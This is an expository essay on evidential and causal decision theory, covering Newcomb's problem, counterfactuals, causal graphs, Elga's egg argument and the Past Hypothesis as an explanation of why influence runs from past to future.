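# Influence on the Future and Inference about the Past in Decision Theory

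## Influence, evidence and what counts as the past

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The standard method is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that option. Since the late 1960s, theorists have disagreed about how to read the words "if the agent takes that option". Learning that a woman will carry an umbrella today makes it reasonable to be more confident that she will stay dry, and also that the morning's forecast was bad. The umbrella helps keep her dry, but it is only a sign of the forecast. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act by how good the news of its performance would be, so both changes in belief count. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks an act by its expected effects and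 holds fixed beliefs about anything the act does not affect, such as the forecast.

In daily life the two rules nearly always lead to the same choice. The best-known case in which they lead to different choices is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem, worked both ways

Boris Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets Newcomb's problem on a game show. The agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent gets the opaque box either way and chooses whether to take the transparent one as well. Yesterday a very reliable oracle predicted this choice. If she predicted that the agent would leave the transparent box ("one-boxing"), a mechanism put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she predicted that the agent would take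 both ("two-boxing"), the mechanism left the opaque box empty. The agent knows all this, is 99% confident, conditional on either choice, that the prediction was right, and is certain that its choice has no influence on the prediction.

Counting a dollar as one unit of value, EDT gives:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The oracle need not be anywhere near this good. One-boxing comes out ahead under EDT as soon as her accuracy passes 50.05%.

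For CDT, let p be the agent's present credence that the opaque box is full. The choice cannot affect the contents, so the same p goes into both lines:

- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is, but p itself depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to one-box. If that probability is q, then p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). An agent that thinks the two choices equally likely has p = 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. An agent sure that it will take both boxes has p = 0.01, so the values are $10,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing is also worth $11,000 under EDT, so the two theories agree about how much this agent should expect to receive. They disagree about the value of one-boxing, which is $990,000 under EDT and $10,000 under CDT.

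This is why it does not refute two-boxers to tell them that they will end up poor, which they already know. Nozick made this point in comments on readers' letters, printed in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column as *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Philosophers leaned the other way in a 2009 survey, with 31.4% favouring two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

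The usual case for two boxes skips the probabilities and goes straight to the payoffs.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The lower row is better in each column, so two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. But dominance reasoning is not always sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He mistakenly treats passing as independent of studying. Dominance reasoning therefore requires the columns to be independent of the act, and the dispute is over what "independent" means.

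The columns can instead be "the oracle was right" and "the oracle was wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither row dominates. These columns have probabilities of 99% and 1% whichever act the agent supposes, so they are probabilistically independent of the act, and using them gives EDT's calculation. But they depend causally on the act, because once the contents are in place, taking or leaving the transparent box makes the oracle right or wrong. The full-or-empty columns are causally independent of the act but heavily correlated with it. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* bases the whole contrast between EDT and CDT on this difference. The two theories can share a single formula for expected utility, provided that EDT's states are probabilistically independent of the acts and CDT's states are causally independent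 of them.

Nozick defended his preference for causal independence with a case about parentage. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died young of a painful hereditary disease, and any child of his will have the gene for it. The same gene inclines people towards scholarship. The man slightly prefers being an academic to being a baseball player, but he takes up baseball because choosing the academic life would be evidence that S is his father. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice affects the man's estimate of who his father is, but not who his father is. Nozick then asked one-boxers how their case differs from this one. He also conceded that a clear case does not settle a hard one just by resembling it, since whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently.

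### Conditioning and intervention

The difference between the two calculations has a compact general form. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write it with three variables: the agent's action a, what the agent then observes or receives, e (for "percept"), and a *hidden state* s, some feature of the world that the agent cannot see and that may influence both a and e. A *causal graph* joins such variables by arrows from causes to effects, without loops, and gives each variable a probability for every setting of its direct causes. Here the arrows run from s to a, from s to e and from a to e, so the joint probability splits into three factors:

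P(s, a, e) = P(s) P(a | s) P(e | s, a)

In Newcomb's problem s can stand for the contents of the opaque box and e for the payout. (Strictly, the contents do not cause the choice. Both go back to the agent's earlier state of mind, which the oracle examined, and a fuller graph would show it.)

*Conditioning* on a means updating on the news that a happened. The news bears on the causes of a as well as its effects, so the probability of the hidden state shifts from P(s) to P(s | a). An EDT agent uses

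P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

*Intervening*, written do(a), means setting the action from outside. The arrows into a then no longer describe how a came about, so one deletes the factor P(a | s) from the product and keeps the rest. Summing over s gives the quantity for a CDT agent:

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s)

The two lines differ only in their last factor. In Newcomb's problem, EDT uses P(full | one box) = 0.99 and P(full | two boxes) = 0.01, while CDT uses P(full) = p for both actions. Unlike intervention, conditioning also requires P(a) to be above zero, because P(s | a) is otherwise undefined. An EDT agent therefore cannot start out certain that it will not do a.

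Most readers will favour CDT in a second example from Everitt and his co-authors. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill, and the agent is holding a kitten that it would enjoy petting. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of people carry the parasite, that 90% of carriers and 50% of everyone else pet the kitten, and that petting is worth 1 and the illness −10. Conditioning on petting raises the probability of infection from 10% to about 17%, while conditioning on not petting lowers it to about 2%. Under EDT, petting is therefore worth about −0.67 and not petting about −0.22, so the agent doesn't pet the kitten. Under CDT, which uses do(a), the probability of infection stays at 10% whether or not the agent pets the kitten. Petting is then worth 0 and not petting −1, so the agent pets it.

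The parasite also illustrates *screening off*. A screens off B from C when B provides no further information about C once A is known. Petting is evidence of illness only because it is evidence of the parasite. Once a doctor knows whether the patient is infected, learning whether the patient petted the kitten doesn't change the prognosis, so infection screens off petting from illness. Similarly, the state of mind that the oracle examined screens off the agent's choice from the contents of the box.

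The two theories agree whenever the agent's other knowledge screens off its act from the hidden state, because P(s | a) then equals P(s) and the formulas coincide. Nozick's would-be academic may be in this position. If the gene works by making people enjoy scholarship, he has already learned what he can about his father by noticing that he would enjoy it, and he learns nothing more by choosing the career. The case is an objection to EDT only if the gene affects choices by some route that he cannot observe in himself. The theories also agree if the agent in Newcomb's problem can see into the opaque box, since it then knows s and both theories recommend taking both boxes. Kment sets out an argument for two-boxing that starts from this fact. The agent can be sure that a better-informed version of itself would take both boxes whatever it saw, and it seems reasonable to defer to that version.

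Cases with this structure require only a fact that the act does not affect but that has different probabilities given different acts, so they can arise without an oracle. Everitt and colleagues mention employers who judge in advance whether an employee is trustworthy, and partners who guess at each other's faithfulness. They add that an artificial agent may face a predictor that has read its source code.

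### The asymmetry stated

Call a fact *unaffected* if it does not causally depend on the act under consideration. CDT's rule for a pending act a is then:

- If X is unaffected by a, P(X | do(a)) = P(X).
- If X is an effect of a, P(X | do(a)) may differ from P(X).

EDT makes no such division and uses P(X | a) for every X. Given the graph, the first line of the rule needs no separate assumption, because summing the post-intervention product P(s) P(e | s, a) over e gives P(s). The substantive assumptions are all in the graph's arrows. Versions of CDT that use counterfactual conditionals or partitions of states instead of graphs are meant to give the same result.

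The rule governs how an agent ranks its possible acts before it performs one, and the agent may still learn from what it does. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), J. Dmitri Gallow describes the orthodox view that an act can inform the agent about matters outside its control, but the agent should not let that information guide the choice. After taking both boxes, a CDT agent updates on its choice as a bystander would and expects the opaque box to be empty.

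David Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, gave a reason to exclude the evidence an act provides about things it cannot change. He objected that EDT "commends an irrational policy of managing the news", in which the agent acts so as to receive good news about those things. A defender of EDT can answer that an act is evidence about hidden states if it is likelier under some of them than under others, and that a reasoner who sets evidence aside should explain why. One-boxers add that they end up richer, to which two-boxers reply that the oracle has rewarded irrationality. Both sides calculate correctly, and the formulas alone do not determine which of them an agent should use.

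### Earlier, upstream and unaffected

People often state CDT's asymmetry as the rule that an agent may hope to change the future but must take the past as given. This wording conflates three properties a fact can have: being earlier than the act, being causally upstream of it (among its causes), and merely being unaffected by it.

| | Earlier than the choice? | A cause of the choice? | Affected by the choice? |
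|---|---|---|---|
| The state of mind that the oracle examined | Yes | Yes | No |
| The contents of the opaque box | Yes | No | No |
| What an isolated double does at the same moment | No | No | No |
| What an isolated replica will choose tomorrow | No | No | No |
| The agent's winnings | No | No | Yes |

Only the last column matters in CDT. Arif Ahmed, a critic of CDT, begins *Causal Decision Theory is false* by remarking that the theory "cares only about the effects of a contemplated act, not its causes". That is true, but CDT also holds fixed the contents of the box, which are neither an effect nor a cause of the choice.

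Being earlier is not necessary either. Lewis showed this in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) by removing what he took to be inessential from Newcomb's problem. The million need only depend on some process that *could* serve to predict the choice and that the choice does not influence. The best example, he thought, is a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament. The replica may choose "before, during, or after" the agent does. If it chooses tomorrow, the fact that decides whether the agent gets the million lies in the future, and the CDT agent still takes the extra thousand because the choice does not influence that fact. The twin prisoner's dilemma, played against a near copy of oneself, is closely related.

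John Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two matching halves, where his double kicks, waves and throws a stone at the same moment he does. He asks whether he therefore controls the double's limbs as well as his own, and admits that it is easy to find grounds for denying this, because the two are causally independent in crucial respects. The correlation is extremely close, and none of it concerns the past. A coin of unknown bias is a simpler example. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, but the first toss doesn't influence the next.

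Some facts that a choice does not affect have no date. Newcomb proposed a variant in which the predictor writes down an expression for a whole number, and the agent gets the million only if the number is prime. Nobody supposes that a choice between boxes could make a number prime. Nozick observed that even someone who believed in backward causation would say only that the choice affected which expression the predictor had written.

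Being earlier than a choice also doesn't guarantee that a fact is unaffected by it. If today's choice could cause yesterday's prediction, as some of Gardner's readers suggested, it would also affect the contents of the box, and a CDT agent would take one box. Standard statements of the problem stipulate that the choice can't cause the prediction. If nothing causes anything earlier than itself, an agent's present actions don't affect anything in its past, so "the past" serves as shorthand for the unaffected facts. This shorthand depends on influence running only from earlier to later. CDT takes that direction from the agent's causal beliefs and does not explain it.

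CDT's asymmetry between past and future concerns which beliefs people may revise on the supposition that they act. It is easy to confuse with two other asymmetries. People have memories, photographs and footprints of the past and nothing comparable of the future, but this difference concerns what an agent can know before it deliberates, and it would hold even for a creature that never chose anything. Many people would also rather have a pain in the past than in the future, which is a fact about what they want.

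## How causal decision theory holds the past fixed

To follow CDT, an agent has to separate the facts its act would affect from those it would not. Philosophers have built this separation into the theory using counterfactual conditionals, partitions of the ways the world might be, or causal graphs. One example can illustrate all three approaches.

Low air pressure often brings a storm. It also lowers the reading on the barometer in Ruth's hall and makes Ruth more likely to stay in bed, in a way she can't feel. This morning she is lying in bed with the curtains closed, deciding whether to get up. Staying in bed is worth 1 unit to her. A storm this afternoon would do 10 units of damage to her seedlings, or 8 if she gets up and covers a few of them. Suppose the pressure is low on 20% of mornings, and a storm follows on 80% of those days and on 10% of other days. Also suppose Ruth stays in bed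 on 75% of low-pressure mornings and 25% of others. She knows all these figures.

Ruth's behaviour is therefore evidence about the weather. The probability of a storm is 24% overall, 40% given that she stays in bed, and about 15% given that she gets up. Under EDT, staying in bed is worth −3 and getting up about −1.2, so she gets up, mainly because getting up is evidence that a storm is less likely. Under CDT, the probability of a storm should stay at 24% whichever act she considers, and getting up helps the seedlings only by preventing 2 units of damage if the storm comes.

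### Counterfactuals

Robert Stalnaker suggested the first method in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Instead of the probability of an outcome given an act, they used the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, S would happen", written A □→ S. As Kevin Dorst sets it out in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, the expected utility of an act is

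U(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Sᵢ) D(Sᵢ)

where D(Sᵢ) is how desirable Sᵢ is. Gibbard and Harper counted a state S as causally independent of the choice between A and B when A □→ S is true if and only if B □→ S is true.

The storm passes this test, since a storm on its way would arrive if Ruth stayed in bed and would also arrive if she got up. Both conditionals therefore have the same probability as the storm, 24%. Staying in bed is worth 1 − 0.24 × 10 = −1.4 and getting up is worth −0.24 × 8 = −1.92, so Ruth stays in bed.

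But the conditionals have another reading. Someone who knows Ruth might say, "If she were to stay in bed, that would be because the pressure had dropped, so there would be a storm." This is *backtracking*, reasoning from a supposed act to what must have been different earlier for it to occur. The sentence is good English, but reading the conditionals this way would bring back the correlation that CDT is supposed to ignore. Gibbard and Harper's formula therefore gives CDT's answers only if something excludes backtracking.

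On Lewis's analysis, roughly, A □→ C is true if C holds in the possible world most similar to the actual one among the worlds where A is true. The analysis therefore depends on what makes worlds similar, which Lewis tried to specify in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). His first priority was to avoid "big, widespread, diverse violations" of the actual laws of nature. His second was to maximize the region of space and time that exactly matches the actual world.

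Suppose Ruth in fact gets up and the laws of nature are deterministic, so the state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time. There are three candidates for the most similar world in which she stays in bed.

- **No law is broken.** This world differs from the actual one at every moment, since an exact match at any moment would have led to Ruth getting up. It has no region of perfect match.
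- **A small miracle happens just before she decides.** A few neurons in her brain fire differently, and from then on the laws run as usual. Everything before the miracle matches the actual world, including the overnight air pressure.
- **A miracle happens afterwards.** Ruth stays in bed, and some minutes later the world becomes exactly as it actually was after she got up. Lewis thought this would take an enormous miracle, because her memory of getting up, the warm kettle and the covered seedlings would all have to be manufactured at once.

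Lewis's ranking counts the second world as more similar to the actual one because it shares the actual history until shortly before the act, so the pressure is held fixed. The match isn't quite complete, since there has to be a short transition in which the neurons misfire and Ruth's morning starts to go differently. In *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, Pruss (2003) states the intended result with suitable caution, saying that backtracking conditionals about earlier events that did not actually happen are *usually* false.

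### Partitions

Lewis's own version of CDT, published in 1981, puts the causal information into the states. He called these states *dependency hypotheses*. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* quotes his definition, on which each is a "maximally specific proposition" that settles which of the outcomes that matter to the agent its present act would influence, and in what way. The agent divides its credence among these hypotheses, works out the value of each act under each hypothesis, and takes the average:

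U(a) = Σ_K P(K) U(a, K)

Ruth needs only two hypotheses if she ignores details that don't matter to her. In one, a storm comes whatever she does, and she can prevent 2 units of damage by getting up. In the other, no storm comes, whatever she does.

| | Storm either way (24%) | No storm either way (76%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in bed | −9 | 1 | −1.4 |
| Get up | −8 | 0 | −1.92 |

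The asymmetry arises because the formula uses the probability of K without conditioning on a. This is reasonable because a dependency hypothesis already specifies what would follow from each of the agent's acts, so no act can make one hypothesis true instead of another. Ruth's staying in bed is evidence for the first hypothesis but does not make it true.

Brian Skyrms proposed a similar sum, often called the *K-expectation*, in which the cells of the partition are the possible settings of the factors outside the agent's influence. In Ruth's case, the cells could be low and normal pressure. Within each cell she uses ordinary conditional probability, so with low pressure staying in bed is worth 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7 and getting up is worth −6.4. With normal pressure the values are 0 and −0.8. Weighting the cells by 20% and 80% again gives −1.4 for staying in bed and −1.92 for getting up. Like an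 EDT agent, Skyrms's agent conditions on its act, but it first holds fixed every factor outside its influence that could make the act misleading evidence.

Lewis thought that the various versions of CDT had more in common than they appear to. Armendt agrees that the four versions he counts (Gibbard and Harper's, Skyrms's, Lewis's and Jordan Howard Sobel's) share a general approach, but finds their differences philosophically significant. One difference concerns chance. If the weather is partly random, there may be no fact about whether a storm *would* have come had Ruth done otherwise. Gibbard and Harper's formula works best if there always is such a fact. Lewis denied that there always is, and his hypotheses can instead specify the chance of a storm under each act.

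### Graph surgery

The third method applies the do(a) of the previous section to decisions. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) traces this "interventionist" version of CDT to a 1994 paper by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour. Judea Pearl, Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern, among others, later developed it.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the graph as a list of equations, one per variable, with each variable determined by its direct causes and a random term for everything else. Ruth's situation then looks like this:

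- Pressure := f₁(ε₁)
- Needle := f₂(Pressure, ε₂)
- Storm := f₃(Pressure, ε₃)
- Act := f₄(Pressure, ε₄)
- Utility := f₅(Act, Storm)

The sign := shows that causation runs from right to left only. To find out what would happen if Ruth stayed in bed, one deletes the fourth equation, replaces Act with "stay in bed" in the others, and changes nothing else. Pressure, needle and storm keep their values or probabilities because Act does not appear in their equations or in those of their causes. Her utility changes because Act appears in its equation. The expected values are again −1.4 and −1.92.

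Surgery of this kind makes sense if each equation describes a separate mechanism, so that something outside can override one and leave the others working. In the easiest case, Ruth pushes the barometer's needle down with her finger. This overrides the mechanism that links the needle to the pressure, so the new reading is no reason to expect a storm. It is less obvious that Ruth overrides anything when she decides to stay in bed, since the pressure is one of the causes of her decision. An interventionist can admit that the deleted equation is part of a true description of how Ruth came to act, because Ruth leaves it out only when she compares the results of her options.

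Sjölander treats surgery, the deletion of an equation, as the model's counterpart of moving to Lewis's closest possible world. Both methods have a property that causal modellers call *consistency*. If an intervention sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway, nothing else changes. Gibbard and Harper likewise held that if the agent actually does a, the most similar world in which it does a is the actual one. Common causes need more care in a graph, because Sjölander's random terms have to be statistically independent. Anything that influences both Ruth's act and the storm must therefore appear in the model as its own variable. If one is left out, a correlation may be mistaken for an effect.

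### Effects in the past

None of the three methods refers to the order of events in time. Lewis was reluctant to rule out backward causation by definition, so his criteria of similarity don't distinguish earlier from later. Dependency hypotheses describe causal dependence, regardless of when the dependent events occur. The mathematics of graphs allows an arrow to point to an earlier event, as long as the arrows form no loop.

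So if an act could affect the past, a CDT agent would take that into account. Suppose Ruth could get up and press a button that sends a message to her neighbour *yesterday evening*, and that he would then have carried all her seedlings indoors. She has not yet looked outside, and nothing the neighbour did influences her choice. Getting up would be worth 0, because it would prevent all the damage, and staying in bed would still be worth −1.4, so CDT would now favour getting up. Ruth no longer holds fixed where the seedlings spent the night, even though it is a fact about the past, because her act can affect it.

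Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem has no arrow from the choice to the prediction, because he regards it as logically impossible for a choice to affect an earlier prediction. This claim is stronger than necessary, since the usual stipulation that the choice does not influence the prediction is enough to leave out the arrow. His claim is an assumption about the world that determines how to draw the graph, and it doesn't follow from the equations or from CDT.

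### Elga's egg

Lewis did not build the direction of time into his criteria, so he had to derive it from the facts. He relied on the claim that a small miracle before an act is enough to change the act, while a miracle that changes the act and restores the actual future must be huge. Adam Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001), argued that this claim is false in many ordinary cases. He noted that CDT is among the theories that rely on counterfactuals being asymmetric in time.

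In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Under Newton's laws, if the velocity of every particle were reversed at 8:05, the process would run backwards. The egg would uncook, and vibrations in the pan and waves in the air would converge on it and throw it up into its closing shell. This is consistent with the laws, but it requires extraordinarily fine coordination among the particles. Of all the microscopic arrangements that look like a cooked egg in a pan, only a tiny fraction would lead to this reversal, and they are scattered in specks and thin strands among the rest. Slightly shifting a few molecules in the pan will therefore almost certainly produce an arrangement outside that fraction. The shifted molecules knock their neighbours off course, the disruption spreads, the waves never form, and the egg sits in the pan and cools.

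Elga then reversed the velocities again. If we take the actual state of the world at 8:05, shift those few molecules, and run the laws backwards, we get a past in which Gretta never cracked the egg. So a *small* miracle at 8:05 gives a world in which she did not crack it and everything after that time is exactly as it actually was.

In that world, the egg began long ago as a puddle of rotten slime in the pan and gradually un-rotted. Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour's videotape shows her doing so, but the memory and the tape came about through similarly improbable coordinated motions of particles. Lewis had assumed that if Gretta never cracked the egg, no traces of her cracking it would exist just before 8:05, so the miracle would have to create them. Elga answers that the traces are already there and are all false. His argument requires a process whose parts are coupled tightly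 enough for a small disturbance to spread. His other examples are milk mixing into coffee, shattering glass, boiling water and popping balloons.

This would be a serious problem for a decision theory that used Lewis's ranking. If Elga's world were the most similar one in which Gretta leaves the egg alone, there would be a cooked egg in the pan at 8:05 whether or not she cracked one. Her act would greatly change what happened before 8:05 but nothing afterwards. Lewis's two criteria give no reason to rank the world with the early miracle as more similar.

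One way to repair the ranking is to admit only worlds that began in the right sort of low-entropy state, which excludes histories like Elga's. Pruss discusses an approach of this kind by Douglas Kutach and points out that it assumes the asymmetry, which Lewis had hoped to derive. Another repair would count breaches of thermodynamic regularities as violations of law, alongside breaches of the fundamental laws, so that slime un-rotting would count heavily against a world. This has much the same drawback, because those regularities already have a direction in time.

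A CDT agent can also do without the ranking. Dependency hypotheses and causal graphs take the agent's causal beliefs as input, and Ruth doesn't need a theory of similarity to believe that she can't change last night's air pressure by staying in bed. This seems a good enough defence of CDT as a rule for choosing. But it doesn't explain why she always takes causes to come before their effects, and Lewis could not have been satisfied with it, since he analysed causal dependence in terms of counterfactuals.

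### Why use a causal rule at all?

If CDT has to take its causal beliefs from elsewhere, one can ask whether an agent needs them. The usual argument that it does comes from cases like Ruth's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists generally hold that a theory can't pick out the reasons that justify a choice without referring to causes.

Defenders of EDT reply that a careful EDT agent would reach the same answer as CDT in the clear cases. Ellery Eells argued that an agent could notice the urge through which a common cause works and condition on that urge, a reply known as the "tickle defence". Richard Jeffrey suggested that the agent should evaluate its acts conditional on having decided on one of them. Vassend argues that both proposals imitate CDT, because the agent in effect conditions on the factors that confound the correlation between act and outcome,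 and identifying those factors requires causal knowledge.

His own argument avoids Newcomb's problem and its relatives, and instead concerns situations in which the best act is clearly one that will not influence the desired outcome. He claims that EDT cannot represent such situations, because under EDT an act is optimal only if the agent thinks it influences the outcome. He also claims that conditioning on confounders does not help.

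A case with invented numbers suggests how such a difficulty can arise. A healthy seedling has a 90% chance of surviving if Ruth leaves it alone and a 50% chance if she feeds it, and she thinks she is equally likely to do either. Its overall chance of survival is then 70%, and leaving it alone raises it to 90%. If "influences survival" means "changes the probability of survival", Ruth promotes the seedling's survival by leaving it alone. The overall probability is always a weighted average of the probabilities given each act, so the probability given the best act for survival must be above that average unless all the acts are equally good. With a causal model, Ruth can say more naturally that the seedling would survive by itself and feeding would interfere.

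In this case, though, the EDT agent still leaves the seedling alone, because 90% is more than 50%. Vassend accepts that an EDT theorist may say that the theory only specifies which probabilities to use, not how to arrive at them. He answers that without restrictions on how each side may justify its probabilities, EDT and CDT would no longer differ. He adds that people often lack precise probabilities and decide by inferences of this kind, and that a complete theory should capture the reasons an act is best. The first answer looks too strong, because the two formulas still favour different acts given the same beliefs about Newcomb's problem. The other two are more convincing, but they show that EDT is an incomplete account of practical reasoning, which is a weaker criticism than saying it leads agents to choose badly.

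### Measuring decision theories against each other

Sjölander criticizes philosophers for repeatedly calling one theory better than another without defining "better". He quotes James Joyce, who is convinced that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, and Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, who conclude the opposite, and finds that neither side supports its view with a formal measure of performance. He also objects that most authors call their probabilities subjective but have no notation to separate what the agent believes from what is true.

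Sjölander therefore adds two variables to the equations, M for the agent's own model of the situation and D for the decision theory it follows. He measures a theory's performance by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker set D to that theory for everyone in a population, for instance through education. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if the agents' models are correct in the respects their theory requires and the theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. This gives CDT only limited support, because under these assumptions a CDT agent picks the act with the highest average utility under intervention, and the measure is also an average under intervention. Anyone who doubts that interventions are the right test will therefore doubt the measure too.

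He also proposes a third theory, personal decision theory, in which agents maximise their own utility under intervention instead of the population's average. Suppose that 60% of people are better off smoking and 40% are better off not smoking, with the better option worth 1 and the worse 0. With correct beliefs about the averages, CDT agents all smoke, and the average utility is 0.6. Agents who follow personal decision theory each choose their better option, and the average is 1. Sjölander proves that no theory does better under his assumptions, but "correct beliefs" in this theory means that every agent knows exactly what each act would bring them, which leaves no uncertainty for a decision theory to deal with. Many causal theorists would also say that CDT was always about the individual agent's prospects. Sjölander suspects that some authors read it this way but says he has not found this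 reading clearly stated.

In his model of Newcomb's problem, the second assumption fails. The predictor may detect which decision theory an agent follows, so there is an arrow from D to the prediction as well as to the act. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction rises when the policy-maker sets D to CDT instead of EDT. With a predictor accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, CDT does better only if

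Δ < x / z

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. If teaching people CDT makes the predictor even 0.2 percentage points more likely to expect them to two-box, they end up poorer on average than people who learned EDT.

Two-boxers can keep their view of the choice itself. An intervention on D can change the prediction because it happens upstream, but an intervention on the act comes too late to do so, and in the same model taking both boxes is still worth exactly x more. A policy-maker who accepts CDT could consistently teach EDT in schools and think that every pupil who later faces the boxes ought to take both.

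## Physical explanations of why we can affect the future and not the past

Causal decision theory leaves agents to form their own beliefs about which way influence runs. It always seems to run from earlier to later, but the basic laws of physics offer no obvious reason for this. As Loewer explains in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, most serious candidates for those laws are symmetric in time. If they allow a sequence of events, they also allow the reverse sequence. Newton's laws allow a rolling ball to warm up a little, slow down and stop. They also allow a ball at rest to cool down and start rolling, although nobody has ever seen this happen. Nor do causes appear in these laws. The equations relate the whole state of a system at one time to its whole state at another, and Bertrand Russell concluded in 1913 that the law of causality was a relic of an earlier age.

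Defining a cause as the earlier of two connected events, roughly as David Hume did, does not remove the need to explain why causes come before their effects. Heitmann (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, shows this with a textbook drug trial. The drug looks helpful overall, since 83% of the patients who took it recovered, against 78% of the others. But it looks harmful within each blood pressure group. Recovery rates with and without the drug were 87% and 93% among patients with low blood pressure, and 69% and 73% among those with high blood pressure. What would happen if everyone took the drug depends on the direction of causation. The group figures are the right guide if blood pressure influenced who took the drug, and the combined figures are if the drug works by lowering blood pressure. One can ask this question without mentioning time, so the alignment of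 causation with time is a further fact that needs an explanation.

### The Past Hypothesis

The best-known explanation comes from David Albert's *Time and Chance* (2000) and Loewer's later work. It starts with the physics of heat, which distinguishes a system's *macrostate* from its *microstate*. The macrostate of a glass of water is its large-scale condition, including its temperature, its volume and the size of any ice cube. Its microstate is the exact position and momentum of every particle. Many microstates realize the same macrostate, and its entropy measures how many.

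Suppose a glass of water contains a half-melted ice cube. Ludwig Boltzmann observed that nearly all the microstates compatible with this macrostate lead to a glass with less ice in it, which explains why ice melts. But because the laws of physics are symmetric in time, nearly all of those microstates also came *from* a glass with less ice in it, which would mean that the cube formed by chance out of lukewarm water. The same reasoning would imply that every photograph and memory arose by chance, rather than from the event it seems to record.

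Albert and Loewer avoid this result by combining three assumptions, which they jointly call the "Mentaculus":

1. the dynamical laws;
2. the *Past Hypothesis*, that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy;
3. a uniform probability distribution over the microstates compatible with that beginning.

The second assumption excludes nearly all the histories in which ice cubes form out of lukewarm water, and also histories like that of Elga's egg. In Loewer's picture, the remaining histories form a tree. The present macrostate is compatible with both rain and no rain tomorrow, so histories branch a great deal towards the future. They branch much less towards the past because they must all lead back to the same beginning.

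The Past Hypothesis also explains why the world contains records of the past. A footprint is evidence that someone walked on a beach only if the sand was soft and damp beforehand. Albert calls the earlier state of the sand a "ready condition", and he calls the low-entropy beginning of the universe "the mother of all ready conditions". He assumes nothing comparable about the end of the universe, so on his account there are no records of the future.

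### From records to influence

To get from records to causes, Albert needs a rule for what would have happened if something had been different. Stradis (2022), in *Backward Causation*, reconstructs Albert's account as follows. An event x causes an event y if both occur and y would not have occurred without x. To find out whether y would have occurred without x, Albert considers the microstates that the laws and the Past Hypothesis allow and in which x does not happen, and picks the one nearest to the actual microstate. He then runs the laws forwards or backwards from it to the time of y, without the miracles that Lewis needs.

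Nobody can calculate with the microstate of the universe, so in practice the method uses probabilities:

1. Take the present macrostate and change it just enough that x does not happen.
2. Spread probability evenly over the microstates that realize this altered macrostate, and discard those that did not evolve from the low-entropy beginning.
3. Run the rest forwards or backwards to the time of y, and find the proportion in which y happens.

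If y happened and the proportion is close to 0, x probably caused y. If the proportion is close to 1, y would probably have happened anyway.

Suppose that Ruth has just got up, and that the air pressure fell last night. In the altered macrostate, she is still in bed, but her barometer and every other barometer in the county still have low readings. Running the laws backwards from this macrostate leads to a fall in pressure in nearly every case, so Ruth's getting up did not cause the fall. This afternoon, Ruth will in fact have covered some of her seedlings. Nothing in the present is a record of that, and running the laws forwards from the macrostate with Ruth in bed almost certainly leads to bare seedlings. Her getting up therefore causes them to be covered.

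Loewer's version is closer to decision theory because it concerns conditionals of the form "if I were to decide D, the probability of E would be p", which Mathias Frisch, a critic of the account, calls "decision counterfactuals". A decision is a small event in a brain. Changing it leaves almost every record, and so the recorded past, as it was, but can have effects far into the future.

The method also favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Whether the opaque box contains the money is part of the present macrostate, so it stays the same when one changes only the agent's choice. This result depends on step 1 as much as on the Past Hypothesis. The Past Hypothesis explains why holding the present fixed also fixes much of the past, but not why someone who supposes a different act should hold the rest of the present fixed. An EDT agent does not hold it fixed.

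### Atlantis and the carp

Albert accepts a surprising consequence of his account. If Atlantis existed but has left no trace, then by his criteria someone who has just kept their fingers still has probably caused Atlantis to exist by doing so. In the altered macrostate, the person has snapped their fingers and there is still no trace of Atlantis. Nearly all histories that lead to a world without traces of a city don't include the city, so the proportion with Atlantis is close to 0.

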